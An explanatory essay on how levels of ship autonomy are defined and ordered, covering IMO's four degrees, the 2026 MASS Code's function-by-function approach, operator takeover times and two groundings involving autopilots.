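# Why autonomy scales become ordered, and whether that misleads safety policy

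## What it means for an autonomy scale to be ordered

An autonomy scale classifies machines by how much they do without people. Engineers have drawn up such scales since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of control shared between a human supervisor and a computer. There are now scales for cars, aircraft, ships and AI software. Most have numbered levels, with a person doing all the work at the bottom and the machine doing it at the top. A higher level is usually taken to mean less need for a human, as Pittman (2024) puts it in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*. Lloyd's Register and DNV, two of the bodies that certify ships, use their levels to set requirements for automated systems, according to Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (maritime autonomous surface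 ships).

The usual reading is hard to apply to ships. A person in a control room ashore might steer one cargo ship with nobody aboard, while another ship steers itself and a crew aboard watches over it. ClassNK's *Towards MASS social implementation* (2023) describes Japanese trials of the self-steering kind, in which coastal container ships and ferries navigated commercial routes from berth to berth and automatically avoided other vessels, including working fishing boats, while seafarers on board kept watch.

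Which of the two is more autonomous? Anyone who counts the people aboard will pick the remote-controlled ship. Anyone who counts the decisions that software makes will pick the crewed one. Ørnulf Jan Rødseth of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean scored such ships in *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors*, a paper in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2018). He gave an unmanned ship under full remote control an automation degree of 0 or 1 out of 4, about the same as an ordinary ship today. A crewed ship whose bridge can stand empty for periods got a 3. (A crew that has to watch more closely than that would bring the score down to 1 or 2, so the gap depends on how far the software can be left alone.)

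### Labels, ranks and distances

Whether one ship can be "more" autonomous than another depends on the kind of scale used to number their levels of autonomy. The standard terms for types of scale come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) defines measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and argues that the rules determine what can be inferred from the numerals.

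On an unordered scale, which Stevens calls nominal, the numerals are only names. His example is the numbers on football players' shirts. From two different numbers, you can tell only that the players are different. The team could swap any two players' numbers, or use letters instead, and the shirts would identify the players just as well.

An ordered (ordinal) scale ranks the things it classifies. Geologists, for example, rank minerals by hardness from 1 for talc, the softest, to 10 for diamond, the hardest. Any ten increasing numbers would give the same ranking, so the gaps between the numbers don't measure how much harder one mineral is than another. The increase in hardness from 9 to 10 is much bigger than the increase from 8 to 9.

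An interval scale has equal steps. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as the rise from 20 to 30, so it makes sense to ask how much warmer one day was than another. But it makes no sense to call 20 degrees twice as hot as 10, because in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. Saying "twice as much" requires a scale with a true zero, such as those for length and weight. Stevens called these ratio scales.

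The difference matters when someone does arithmetic. Suppose a fleet has one ship at level 1 and one at level 3. Calling its average level 2 assumes that the steps are equal, and few designers of autonomy scales have tried to show that theirs are. Stevens thought averages of ranks were strictly improper but often useful. Statisticians have also disputed his typology itself, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using it as a guide for statistical software. That dispute is mostly about which calculations to allow, and it doesn't undermine the more basic distinction between a name and a rank. By Stevens's test, a scale is nominal if any two of its values can be swapped at will.

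A reader can't tell from a digit alone which kind of scale it belongs to. The 3 in "Degree 3" could just identify something, as a shirt number does, or give its place in an order, as a hardness rating does.

### Items that cannot be put in one line

A collection can also have a real order among some of its members and none among others, and this is the possibility that fits the two ships.

Flat A has 90 square metres of floor and 10 of garden, flat B has 60 and 40, and flat C has 50 and 5. Someone who wants more of both will prefer either A or B to C. We can't tell from these figures whether they will prefer A or B, because A has more floor and B has more garden.

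Mathematicians call this a partial order. When items are compared on several attributes, one outranks another only if it is at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one. Two items are incomparable when each is higher than the other on some attribute, as A and B are. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (Mwafise, 2024) gives the general definition, which has three conditions. Every item is at least as high as itself. Two items that are each at least as high as the other are the same item. If x is at least as high as y, and y is at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z. These conditions allow incomparable pairs. A total order, the kind that fits on a single line, is a partial order in which every pair is comparable.

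One can always extend a partial order into a single ranking without contradicting it. Such a ranking is called a linear extension, and there is usually more than one. From lowest to highest, the flats can go C, A, B or C, B, A. Both rankings are consistent with the figures, so choosing between them takes an extra decision. A buyer could compare floor area first and use the garden only to break ties, which puts A on top, or compare gardens first, which puts B on top. The buyer could also add the areas up, counting each square metre of garden as worth *w* square metres of floor. The flats' areas don't determine *w*, so the buyer has to choose it. A then scores 90 + 10*w* and B scores 60 + 40*w*. They tie when *w* is 1, and B wins whenever *w* is larger.

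The same structure appears in four of the arrangements from Rødseth's 2018 paper:

| Arrangement | People aboard | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ship's bridge today | In control | 0 |
| Nobody aboard, full remote control | None | 0 or 1 |
| Crewed ship, bridge empty for periods | On call | 3 |
| Nobody aboard, software in control within set limits, operator available ashore | None | 3 |

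If fewer people aboard and more automation both count as "higher", then a conventional crewed ship ranks lowest and an unmanned ship under software control ranks highest, however the two criteria are weighted. A remote-controlled ship and a crewed automated ship fall between them, but the criteria don't rank one above the other, because the first has fewer people aboard and the second has more automation. People can therefore agree on both ends of a scale even when the criteria don't determine the order of the middle.

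Designers do make the extra decision, sometimes explicitly. In *Levels of autonomy for ships*, Rødseth and colleagues (2022) arrange ships in a grid by degree of automation and degree of human control. They then convert the grid into levels, based on how owners are likely to organise their crews, because levels are more useful in practice. *Learning to Swim*, a paper on the design of an autonomous ship, points out that the four degrees of autonomy introduced in 2018 by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, also combine manning and automation.

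Statisticians who build composite rankings of countries or universities know this problem well. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) advises leaving attributes unaggregated when important trade-offs between them make target weights hard to assign. It also warns against treating the weights in a formula as a measure of each attribute's importance. A regulator who numbers a list of ship types may make these trade-offs without recording any weights.

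### Automation, autonomy, remote operation and absence of people

The choice is easy to miss because people use "autonomous" for at least four different properties.

*Automation of a task* means that a control system does something people commonly did before. We can infer little about how hard a task is from the fact that it is automated. Rødseth gives the example of a thermostat, which is a very simple device but arguably fully autonomous, because it holds a room's temperature with no human help.

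*Autonomy* is harder to define. Rødseth and Wennersberg use a definition from the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for autonomous ships. Equipment is automatic if it can work without human control under specified conditions. It is autonomous if its makers have also designed and verified it to work under certain conditions with no human assistance. In their example, a ship's autopilot is autonomous on open water when the operator knows that no collision is possible for a good while. Among obstacles it is only automatic, because someone has to keep judging whether it is still safe to leave it on. Connecting it to a radar that warns the operator well before any danger makes it autonomous again.

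Rødseth and Wennersberg conclude that autonomy is either present or absent and has no levels. The example supports a slightly weaker claim, that autonomy is relative to conditions, which can be wider or narrower. An autopilot that works unaided in fog and in clear weather has, in a reasonable sense, more autonomy than one that works unaided only in clear weather. But an autopilot that copes with fog but not traffic and one that copes with traffic but not fog are another incomparable pair. Rødseth and Wennersberg accept that such differences exist but doubt that anyone can easily put them on a numeric scale.

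IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in 2026, defines *remote operation* as running a ship's functions from outside the ship. A person still makes the decisions but does so from somewhere else.

*Absence of people* describes who is aboard, which doesn't settle who or what is in control. Rødseth and Wennersberg argue that it doesn't belong in the definition of autonomy. Moving the operator changes only how long that person needs to take over, and the automation can safely be left alone if it can predict trouble further ahead than that. Their rough estimates of this time are probably under a minute for an operator in a control room and perhaps 20 minutes for a crew asleep in their cabins. The control-room figure is based partly on experiments with car drivers, and they say an exact one is not possible yet.

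The four properties are connected. For example, an unmanned ship needs some autonomy, if only for when it loses contact with the shore. But a ship can have some of the properties without the others, and this happens often enough to matter. The preamble to the MASS Code states that remote control of functions the crew would otherwise perform can make a vessel a "maritime autonomous surface ship" (MASS), but that enhanced automation alone does not. A ship can therefore count as a MASS even if a person steers it remotely for the whole voyage.

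*A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Gyagenda and Roth, 2023) describes a test of ten autonomy frameworks on six unmanned aircraft. Four frameworks could classify all six aircraft, but only one could do so unambiguously. Even that framework did not distinguish among an aircraft that could fly unsupervised, one that needed supervision, and one that a person flew entirely by remote control.

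### Terms for talking about safety

A few more terms are needed before the scales can be compared with the rules built on them.

An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. For a ferry, it might be one sheltered fjord, in daylight, with light traffic. The term comes from the car industry. The MASS Code uses it to cover events inside the machine, such as a component failure, as well as weather and geography.

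*Fallback* covers what happens, and who acts, when the system can no longer do its task. At sea, it may simply mean dropping anchor or shutting down the engines. Rødseth and Wennersberg prefer the word to "minimal risk condition", a common alternative, because a ship in fallback is not necessarily at its safest; the risk only has to be tolerable.

A *risk profile* is the set of ways in which a system can fail, with the likelihood and harm of each kept separate. For example, a lost radio link and a watchkeeper falling asleep are two entries, and combining them into one score requires deciding how much weight to give each. A *tier* is a band in a rule or policy that carries a fixed set of duties, such as an inspection before launch for every system at level 3 or above.

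Risk is *monotone* along a scale if it never falls as the level rises. In symbols, if level *a* is below level *b*, then risk(*a*) ≤ risk(*b*). Tiers that add duties at higher levels make most sense when this holds, but it can fail. Rødseth (2018) advises ship designers to avoid automation degree 2 in most cases and build degree 3 instead. At degree 2, the software is capable but nobody has defined its limits. At degree 3, it detects its own limits and calls for help in time. Rødseth expected degree 3 to be easier to test and to demand less of the operator's attention, though he had not studied the effect on operators. If he is right, moving up from degree 2 to degree 3 can make a ship safer.

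The cases that follow bear on why autonomy scales keep becoming ordered and whether that order misleads the people who write safety rules. The IMO stated that its four degrees were not a hierarchy, yet in 2026 the shipping news site gCaptain was still describing "four levels of autonomy" that range from conventional ships up to fully autonomous ones. Researchers disagree about whether the order is misleading. Pittman cites Bradshaw and colleagues, who hold that discrete levels are meaningless at best and dangerous at worst, alongside others who consider levels vital for comparing systems. Much of the answer depends on whether risk consistently rises or falls with the level number, which has to be checked separately for each scale.

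## The four degrees of ship autonomy and the code that replaced them

IMO wrote its treaties assuming that every ship would carry a crew. In May 2018 its Maritime Safety Committee started a review, called a regulatory scoping exercise, to find out which rules would cause problems for ships that could operate without one. IMO (2018) planned it in two steps. Reviewers would first check how each provision in an agreed list of treaties and codes applied to ships "with varying degrees of autonomy" and whether it ruled such ships out. They would then work out how best to deal with the problems they found. The committee asked a correspondence group to test the method on parts of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and report back in December.

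It is hard to judge whether a rule suits "an autonomous ship" in general. A rule that requires a lookout on the bridge raises one problem if the lookout sits ashore and another if software does the looking. IMO therefore gave the reviewers four kinds of ship to test each rule against. The circular that reported the results in 2021, MSC.1/Circ.1638, defines them roughly as follows:

| Degree | IMO's name for it | Who or what controls the ship | Who is aboard |
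|---|---|---|---|
| One | Ship with automated processes and decision support | Seafarers aboard, though some operations may be automated and at times unsupervised | Seafarers, ready to take control |
| Two | Remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board | People at another location | Seafarers, available to take control |
| Three | Remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board | People at another location | No seafarers |
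| Four | Fully autonomous ship | The ship's operating system, which can make decisions and determine actions by itself | Not stated |

IMO added that the list is not in hierarchical order and that a ship could operate at more than one degree during a single voyage.

The disclaimer was reasonable for the review because the degrees were test cases, and their numbers were only names by Stevens's test. A reviewer who asked whether a rule on fire patrols works with nobody aboard would have reached the same answer if IMO had called that case "B" or "Degree One".

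But assumption 10 in Table 1 of the same circular uses the phrase "higher degrees", which makes no sense for an unordered list. This is only one phrase, and the drafters may have wanted a quick way to refer to ships with fewer people on board. Even so, readers can understand it that way only if they already take the numbers as ranks.

A shipmasters' representative close to the negotiations had done the same thing more than two years earlier, calling the degrees levels when they were only a few months old. The *MSC 100 Report*, written for the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA), covers the papers for the December 2018 meeting and supports a suggestion from IMO's secretariat to concentrate on "Autonomy Level, 2,3 and 4".

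### How much law each degree would change

In the second step, the reviewers chose a remedy for each treaty at each degree. They could rely on an interpretation or on a clause that lets a government accept an equivalent arrangement. They could also recommend amending the treaty, writing a new one, or doing nothing. Table 3 of the circular sets out the choices.

Most rows call for more legal change after degree One because, as the preamble to the MASS Code explains, existing instruments assume that a ship has at least a minimum crew on board to carry out the tasks that keep it safe. Degree One fits that assumption, since seafarers are aboard and ready to take over. From degree Two on, someone has to decide whether a control room ashore counts as a bridge, and at degree Three, whether a ship with nobody on board has a master. IMO put the meaning of "master", "crew" and "responsible person"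 among the most urgent questions the review raised.

Two rows follow a different pattern: those for the treaties on training, certification and watchkeeping for seafarers in general (STCW) and for fishing vessel crews (STCW-F). In both, the need for legal change peaks at degrees Two and Three and falls to "no action" at degree Four.

The basic reason is that the reviewers assumed a degree Four ship would have no seafarers aboard, so there was nobody to train. But a degree Three ship has no seafarers aboard either, so the difference seems to be the person ashore. At degrees Two and Three, somebody ashore is still steering the ship and keeping watch, and the law has to settle whether that person is a seafarer who needs a seafarer's certificate. At degree Four, the review assumed that software does this work, so the question doesn't arise.

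So even in IMO's own table, the amount of legal work doesn't consistently rise or fall with the degree of autonomy. The table measures how badly a treaty's wording fits a kind of ship, not how dangerous the ship is. A treaty may need amending for a perfectly safe ship because it uses the word "master" in the wrong place. The "no action" entries in the training rows mean only that the training treaties had nothing to regulate at degree Four. They don't imply that a degree Four ship is less likely to hit something than a degree Three ship.

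That entry also depends heavily on the assumption that a fully autonomous ship has no human supervisor. If there is a supervisor ashore, somebody has to decide what that person must know, and the row is no longer empty. IMO later took this view in the MASS Code.

### The combination that the degrees leave out

Each step between degrees changes something different. Control moves from the ship to the shore between One and Two, the seafarers leave between Two and Three, and software replaces the people in control between Three and Four. No single property increases at every step. Automation could even decrease from One to Two, because a degree One ship has automated processes by definition, while the definition of degree Two doesn't mention automation.

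Degrees Two, Three and Four do fit into a simple grid. The circular has no such grid, but its definitions and the assumption about crews are enough to draw one:

| | Seafarers aboard | No seafarers aboard |
|---|---|---|
| **People ashore control the ship** | Degree Two | Degree Three |
| **Software controls the ship** | (no degree) | Degree Four |

If having fewer people aboard and having software in control both count as "higher", then degree Three outranks degree Two, because both are controlled in the same way but Three has no seafarers aboard. Degree Four outranks degree Three, because neither has seafarers aboard but software controls Four. By these criteria, degrees Two, Three and Four do have a real order from low to high.

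The empty cell represents a ship that software controls with seafarers aboard. It ranks above degree Two and below degree Four. But neither it nor degree Three ranks above the other, because degree Three has fewer people aboard but less software in control. With all four cells filled, the order is a diamond, with degree Two at the bottom, degree Four at the top and the other cells side by side between them.

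The two middle cells cannot be ranked against each other without an extra decision. IMO's list omits one of them, so the remaining three have a clear order and the list looks like a ladder. Omitting the other middle cell would have had the same effect, but omitting Two or Four would have left the incomparable pair in the list. The disclaimer is therefore a little odd, because degrees Two to Four do have an order on these two criteria, even though the full set of ships that owners might build has no single order.

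A crewed ship controlled by software can fit the definitions of both degree One and degree Four. Degree Four covers any ship whose operating system can make decisions by itself, and its definition doesn't mention the crew, so read literally it includes a ship with twenty people aboard. Degree One allows operations to be automated and at times unsupervised while seafarers stand ready to take control. The Japanese ferries that steered themselves from berth to berth while their crews watched could therefore go in either degree. If they belong in degree One, they share it with ships that have much simpler automation. If they belong in degree Four, the review's assumption that such ships have no seafarers is wrong, and so is the "no action" in the training rows.

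The grid also oversimplifies control of a ship by treating it as a single thing that either people or software have. Software might choose the course while an engineer ashore runs the engines and a mate on board looks after the cargo. The grid classifies whole ships, so it can't describe that arrangement, and neither can the four degrees.

### From kinds of ship to functions

The bodies that certify ships raised this point before the review was over. In February 2021, the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members include Lloyd's Register and DNV, sent the committee a paper commenting on earlier submissions. IACS (2021) proposed re-evaluating the degrees by function, with requirements that would apply wherever a system replaces a human and wherever a remote operator replaces a person on board. A ship can make either change without the other, so the proposal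 would in effect separate two questions that the degrees had combined.

IMO had not yet abandoned the degrees when the review ended in 2021. It suggested that a new instrument could take the form of a "MASS Code", which should be "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy". Japan and Russia then proposed such a code, built around goals instead of detailed prescriptions. They listed "revision of the definitions of MASS and/or degrees of autonomy, as necessary" among the matters to consider alongside it, so the degrees might still have survived in revised form.

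None of the four degrees appears in the main text, annexes or model certificates of the MASS Code, which the committee adopted in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). IMO kept its definition of a MASS as a ship that "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction", so the Code still recognises that ships can be more or less independent. But it doesn't divide that independence into steps, and no duty depends on how independent a ship is.

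IMO invited governments to give effect to the Code on 1 July 2026. The Code is non-mandatory, so most of its provisions use the word "should", but IMO drafted it with a view to making it mandatory later. It covers cargo ships with autonomous or remote functions when the country whose flag the ship flies decides that complying with the ordinary rules is impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover warships or high-speed cargo craft.

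### Modes of operation

The Code describes the *modes of operation* of a ship's functions, rather than classifying ships as the degrees did. IMO defines these modes as the conditions under which functions are operated, "autonomous or remotely-operated, with or without persons on board". Those are the two axes of the grid. The Code includes autonomous operation with people aboard, which the degrees left out, and it doesn't number the combinations.

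The mode of operation can also differ from one function to the next. The Code divides navigation alone into four sub-functions: planning the voyage, keeping track of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. If a ship has a crew, the crew, an operator ashore or software could perform each sub-function, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations (including the conventional ship, where the crew does everything). Without a crew there are two choices for each, which gives another 16. Many of these 97 arrangements would be impractical, but a list of four degrees still leaves out a lot.

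Paragraph 8.6.2 lists five items that a description of a mode should identify. The table below applies them to collision avoidance on two invented ships, one crewed and automated, the other uncrewed and remotely controlled.

| Item to identify | Crewed ship with automated navigation | Uncrewed ship under remote control |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions are autonomous or remotely operated | Collision avoidance is autonomous | Collision avoidance is remotely operated |
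| Which agents, human or software, perform them | Software decides when and where to turn | An operator decides when and where to turn |
| Who or what supervises them, and how | The officer on watch follows the software's decisions on a display | The master follows the operator's decisions on a second display |
| Where the agents are | Aboard | In a remote operations centre |
| Which other systems and people take part | Radar, cameras, steering gear | Radar, cameras, steering gear, the communications link |

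An inspector can use this description to decide what to check. On the first ship, it would be sensible to ask whether the officer has enough warning to step in, and on the second, what happens when the link drops. Neither column shows which ship is "more autonomous", and the inspector doesn't need to know that to do the job. The hazards of the two arrangements need a separate comparison.

The Code also allows modes to change during a voyage. An owner might use software on the open sea and a remote operator near port. The concept of operations, a document that describes how the ship will be used, should set out the procedure and criteria for each change. A record attached to the ship's certificate lists every function for each phase of the voyage, with its possible modes, who performs and supervises it, and where they are. IMO had accepted in the circular that a ship could move between degrees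 during a voyage, but each degree described the whole ship.

### Approving the functions and the ship

The requirements apply function by function. A ship has to meet the requirements for a navigation sub-function only if that sub-function will be autonomous or remotely operated, but they then apply even if people on board handle everything else. The model certificate has boxes for nine technical chapters, from navigation and connectivity to fire protection and machinery, and the inspecting authority ticks the ones that apply.

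Approval is for the ship as a whole. IMO sets out five steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. Inspectors examine the individual systems during testing. Looking at the whole ship as well makes sense because functions affect one another. If the owner assesses the risks of one function on its own, the assessment should also cover the consequences for the others.

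The rules for failures follow the same thinking. Each system has its own operational design domain, and the ship has an *operational envelope*, which describes what the whole vessel can and can't safely do. Suppose fog puts a camera outside its design domain. If radar and the remaining equipment can still keep the ship within its envelope, the ship is in a "degraded state" and can carry on. If they can't, it should enter a fallback state its designers have planned, and if that fails, a contingency plan takes over. A ship may need several fallback states, and being in one should not create an intolerable risk.

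On a tiered scale, a ship's level determines how much evidence its owner should supply. Under the Code, the detail should instead be proportional to the ship's complexity, its novelty and the associated risk, and the number of independent safeguards should be proportional to the risk. IMO gives no formula for combining these, and leaves a good deal to "the satisfaction of the Administration", meaning the flag state's authorities. This avoids the false precision of a level number, but two flag states could ask for different amounts of evidence for the same ship, and an owner can't easily predict what either will want. Classification societies that tie their requirements to levels are more predictable in this respect, despite the levels' faults.

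In return, the Code can account for changes in risk that don't change a ship's degree. IMO gives the example of a remote operations centre whose operators have approval to control one ship. If the company adds a second ship there, the assumptions behind the approval may need review, because the operators now have to divide their attention. Yet if both ships are remotely controlled and uncrewed, both are at degree Three before and after the change.

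### A master in every mode

In every mode, a human master should be responsible for the ship and have the means to intervene. The master may be aboard or in a remote operations centre. Different masters can take charge during a voyage, but only one at a time. Each needs enough time to understand the situation before accepting command. If anyone is on board, the master should be too, to look after their safety.

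Under this last rule, the master of what IMO used to call a degree Two ship must be aboard because seafarers are, even though operators ashore control the vessel. Responsibility and hands-on control can therefore be in different places. A label such as "remotely controlled" describes only the control, and would mislead a regulator who needs to know whom to hold responsible.

The rule changes the last degree, the "fully autonomous ship", even more. The Code does not provide for a ship that sails without needing anybody, as the name suggests. IMO considers that operation without any human interaction "has limitations", and concludes that the crew or remote operators in charge should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions, with ample time and enough information to do so. The master should also receive the ship's alerts at all times. An uncrewed ship that steers itself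 across an ocean still has a master ashore, who could be asked to take over at any point in the crossing.

The Code says that remote operators at any level of responsibility should hold qualifications no lower than those in the STCW Convention, with further training in remote operation. The review had assumed that ships at degree Four would have no seafarers, so it found that the convention needed no action at that degree. Once every uncrewed ship has a master ashore who is responsible for it, training matters as much at degree Four as at degree Three.

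Requiring a master doesn't guarantee useful oversight, because a person may be legally responsible for a ship and still be too slow or too poorly informed to prevent an accident. The provisions on time and information are meant to address this, but they don't specify how long "ample time" is, and Rødseth and Wennersberg's estimates of how long operators need were rough. Flag states will have to work out what is enough for each ship.

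### Four levels in the press

The four degrees outlasted the review they were made for, and gCaptain was still describing them in 2026. They fit the Code badly because the lowest degree includes conventional ships, which the Code doesn't cover, and the description of the highest as "fully autonomous" leaves out the master whom the Code puts in charge.

Shipping Australia (2026) published a more accurate account on 19 June, less than two weeks before the Code was due to take effect. According to the article, the Code uses "more operational language" and covers how functions are designed, operated, limited and monitored, "instead of placing the whole ship into degrees of autonomy". The article lists fifteen things to examine, including task allocation, fallback arrangements, connectivity and human oversight.

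The contrast is correct about the degrees but can be taken too far. The Code does assess the whole ship, through its operational envelope and the approval process, but doesn't give it a number. The model certificate has no space for a degree of autonomy, so anyone who wants to report one has to work it out from the attached record, and may well get a different answer for each function and each part of the voyage.

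## A remote-controlled ship and a crewed automated ship compared

Crew size and the degree of automation don't settle whether an uncrewed ship steered from shore is more autonomous than a crewed ship that steers itself. The two ships fail in different ways, so regulators have to compare their risks hazard by hazard. One could still be more dangerous overall, and if regulators knew which, they could rank the two by risk and ignore autonomy.

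| Hazard | Which ship is worse | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the data link | Remote-controlled | Reasoning from how the ship works |
| Attack on the control centre | Remote-controlled | Reasoning from how the ship works |
| One operator with several ships | Remote-controlled | Reasoning from how the ship works |
| Poor sense of the ship's motion | Remote-controlled | Reasoning from how the ship works |
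| Fire or flooding | Remote-controlled, for ship and cargo | Study of 100 past accidents |
| People at risk in an accident | Crewed | Casualty records |
| Inattention | Probably crewed | Official inquiry into a 1995 grounding |
| Confusion about which system is in control | Unclear | Official inquiry into a 2024 shipwreck; expert survey |

The remote-controlled ship is worse in five rows and the crewed ship in two. A single row, such as fire, could outweigh several others, so this count doesn't show that the remote-controlled ship is more dangerous overall.

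Four of the five judgements against the remote-controlled ship also rest on reasoning alone, because there is so little experience with large uncrewed ships. In January 2021, the shipping magazine Hansa (2021) wrote that no large uncrewed cargo ships were in operation, which ruled out a simple side-by-side comparison. According to *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels* (Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala, 2017), most uncrewed craft have been police and naval boats of up to 10 tonnes, which tell us little about a fire in a bulk carrier. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) noted that most autonomous ship projects were still confined to fixed areas of fairly sheltered national waters. Fan, Montewka and Zhang (2022) also found no general method for comparing risk across operating modes, so they proposed one in *A risk comparison framework for autonomous ships navigation*.

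### How long a person needs to take over

Rødseth and Wennersberg's test for whether a ship's automation can be left unattended depends on how quickly help can act. A crew aboard a ship that steers itself is close by but can still be slow to act, so it is not necessarily an advantage under this test.

The test compares two times. The *maximum response time*, T_MR, is how long the operator needs to understand the situation well enough to control the ship safely. The *minimum deadline*, T_DL, is how far ahead the automation can reliably predict that it won't need the operator. It is safe to leave the automation alone only if

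T_DL > T_MR

under the conditions at the time. This is a necessary condition and not a sufficient one, because an operator who takes over in time can still make the wrong decision.

The condition separates three ways of running a ship. In the first, the ship is outside the circumstances its automation was designed for, so a person is in control and must be able to act at once. In the second, the ship is within those circumstances and the software can steer, but it cannot predict for how long. T_DL is therefore unknown, and someone has to keep paying attention. In the third, the software can predict far enough ahead to alert the operator in time, so the operator is free to do something else. Rødseth and Wennersberg count only the third as autonomy, which is why they hold that autonomy is either present or absent.

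The threshold is sharp, but the quantities it compares are continuous. T_DL is measured in minutes, so one could rank two ships by it on the same stretch of water in the same weather. The ranking would still not show which ship was safe to leave alone, because the ship with the longer T_DL may also have a slower operator.

Their rough estimate of T_MR for an operator ashore is under a minute, which leaves a margin over the roughly seven seconds car drivers needed in experiments. The estimate assumes a control room where each operator has at most six ships and can pass complicated incidents to colleagues. A crew awake on or near the bridge would need about as long as the operator ashore. The 20-minute figure for a sleeping crew applies when nobody ashore is on call.

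Suppose two ships are heading straight for each other at 15 knots each. The gap closes by half a nautical mile every minute. The automation has to raise the alarm when the other ship is at least half a mile away if the operator needs one minute, and at least ten miles away if the operator needs 20. Both figures leave out the room the ship needs to turn. Rødseth and Wennersberg think a 20-minute forecast may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. It would be much harder in a busy strait, where other ships keep changing course.

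So a self-steering ship with a crew aboard can need better automation than one with nobody aboard, because the crew may be asleep when they are needed. An operator asleep ashore would be just as slow to take over. This applies only when software is steering. If a person is steering remotely, no handover is needed unless the remote control is interrupted.

### Two groundings with a crew on the bridge

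The timing condition depends on the automation detecting when it is in trouble. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in which it couldn't. The cruise ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with an autopilot that followed a programmed route using satellite positions. The cable to the satellite antenna came apart, and the receiver began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot could not detect the change, so it kept steering by the estimates while the ship drifted west.

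The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the same receiver. One of them saw a radar target about when and where he expected a buoy and assumed it was the buoy, although glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it. Later the lookouts reported a yellow light and several red ones. The officer on watch acknowledged the reports but did nothing more. At about 22:25 on 10 June the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

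The weather was clear, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. It blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, poor training, flaws in the bridge system's design and procedures, and the watch officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. No alarm prompted the officers to take over, so how fast they could have done so made no difference.

An operator ashore with the same receiver would have seen the same false position, and would have had no lookouts to report the lights. But someone who is steering has more reason to study the surroundings than someone watching a machine steer. Inattention is therefore probably worse on the crewed automated ship, but the grounding is evidence only that watchkeepers can miss warning signs for hours.

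HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy survey ship, was lost because its crew didn't know that the autopilot was on. On 5 October 2024 it was surveying close to a reef off Samoa with 75 people aboard. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed what happened from the bridge recorder:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15:57 | The officer in charge of the ship reports that it won't turn to starboard |
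| 18:16:43 | The officer orders the thrusters astern, but they don't follow |
| 18:17:00 | The thrusters reach full power, still pushing the ship forward |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengages the autopilot and regains full control |

The ship reached the reef two minutes after the first report, but the crew took almost twelve minutes to find the cause. The court found no evidence of a thruster failure, and switching off the autopilot was the correct first step even for a real one. The ship later caught fire, capsized and sank after everyone had got off.

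Rødseth and Wennersberg estimate that people who are awake and on the bridge should need less than a minute to respond. Their estimate doesn't allow for a crew that misunderstands what the machine is doing, in which case T_MR may have no upper limit. Besides confusion over the autopilot, the New Zealand Defence Force inquiry found poor planning and gaps in training. For example, a supervisor on the bridge lacked the qualification required for that ship.

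It isn't clear that remote control would reduce such confusion. A person ashore steers throughout, which removes some opportunities for confusion, but handovers between control rooms and backup systems create others. In *Exploring the MASS-DoA2 control-switching mechanism*, Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2025) reviewed guidelines and surveyed captains and researchers about remotely controlled ships that also carry seafarers. They identified 11 situations in which control might pass between the shore, the software and the crew, and they consider the unclear rules for doing so a new risk. A ship with nobody aboard would avoid the handovers that involve a crew.

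IMO deals with this hazard in the MASS Code's chapters on remote operation and navigation. Only one location should be able to exercise control at a time, and displays both ashore and aboard should show which one it is. The means of overriding automatic navigation should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides. On the Manawanui everyone knew that the bridge was in control. What they missed was that the autopilot was still on, so a display of location wouldn't have helped. A separate provision, on indicators of what the software is doing, comes closer to that problem. (The Code doesn't cover warships, and both of these ships had much simpler automation than a vessel that avoids traffic by itself.)

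### Steering from ashore

If the data link fails, a crewed ship loses some advice from the office, while a remote-controlled ship loses the person steering it. Even an alert operator can't regain control until the link returns. In the meantime, the ship's automatic systems have to keep it safe.

IMO's provisions on connectivity aim first to prevent loss of the link. The link should keep its full capacity after any single failure, and the most important data should get through first when capacity drops. The owner should monitor the link and plan for the ship to enter a fallback state when necessary. The machinery should tolerate loss of the link, and it should be possible to activate the anchor automatically or remotely. A ship may need several fallbacks, partly because anchoring doesn't work in deep water.

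An attack on the control centre could be worse than a lost link, because the attacker might be able to steer the ship, or several ships at once. A crewed ship can also be attacked, and security testers have falsified positions and deleted radar contacts on conventional ships. But a crew on board can look out of the window and may be able to steer by hand.

For a breach at the control centre, IMO recommends early detection and a separate mechanism that can cut off the centre's communications and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state until a secure centre can take over, unless someone can control it from another location, such as the ship itself. It should reconnect to the original centre only once the owner has confirmed that the centre is secure. This defence deliberately cuts the link, so it only works if the ship can cope with losing it.

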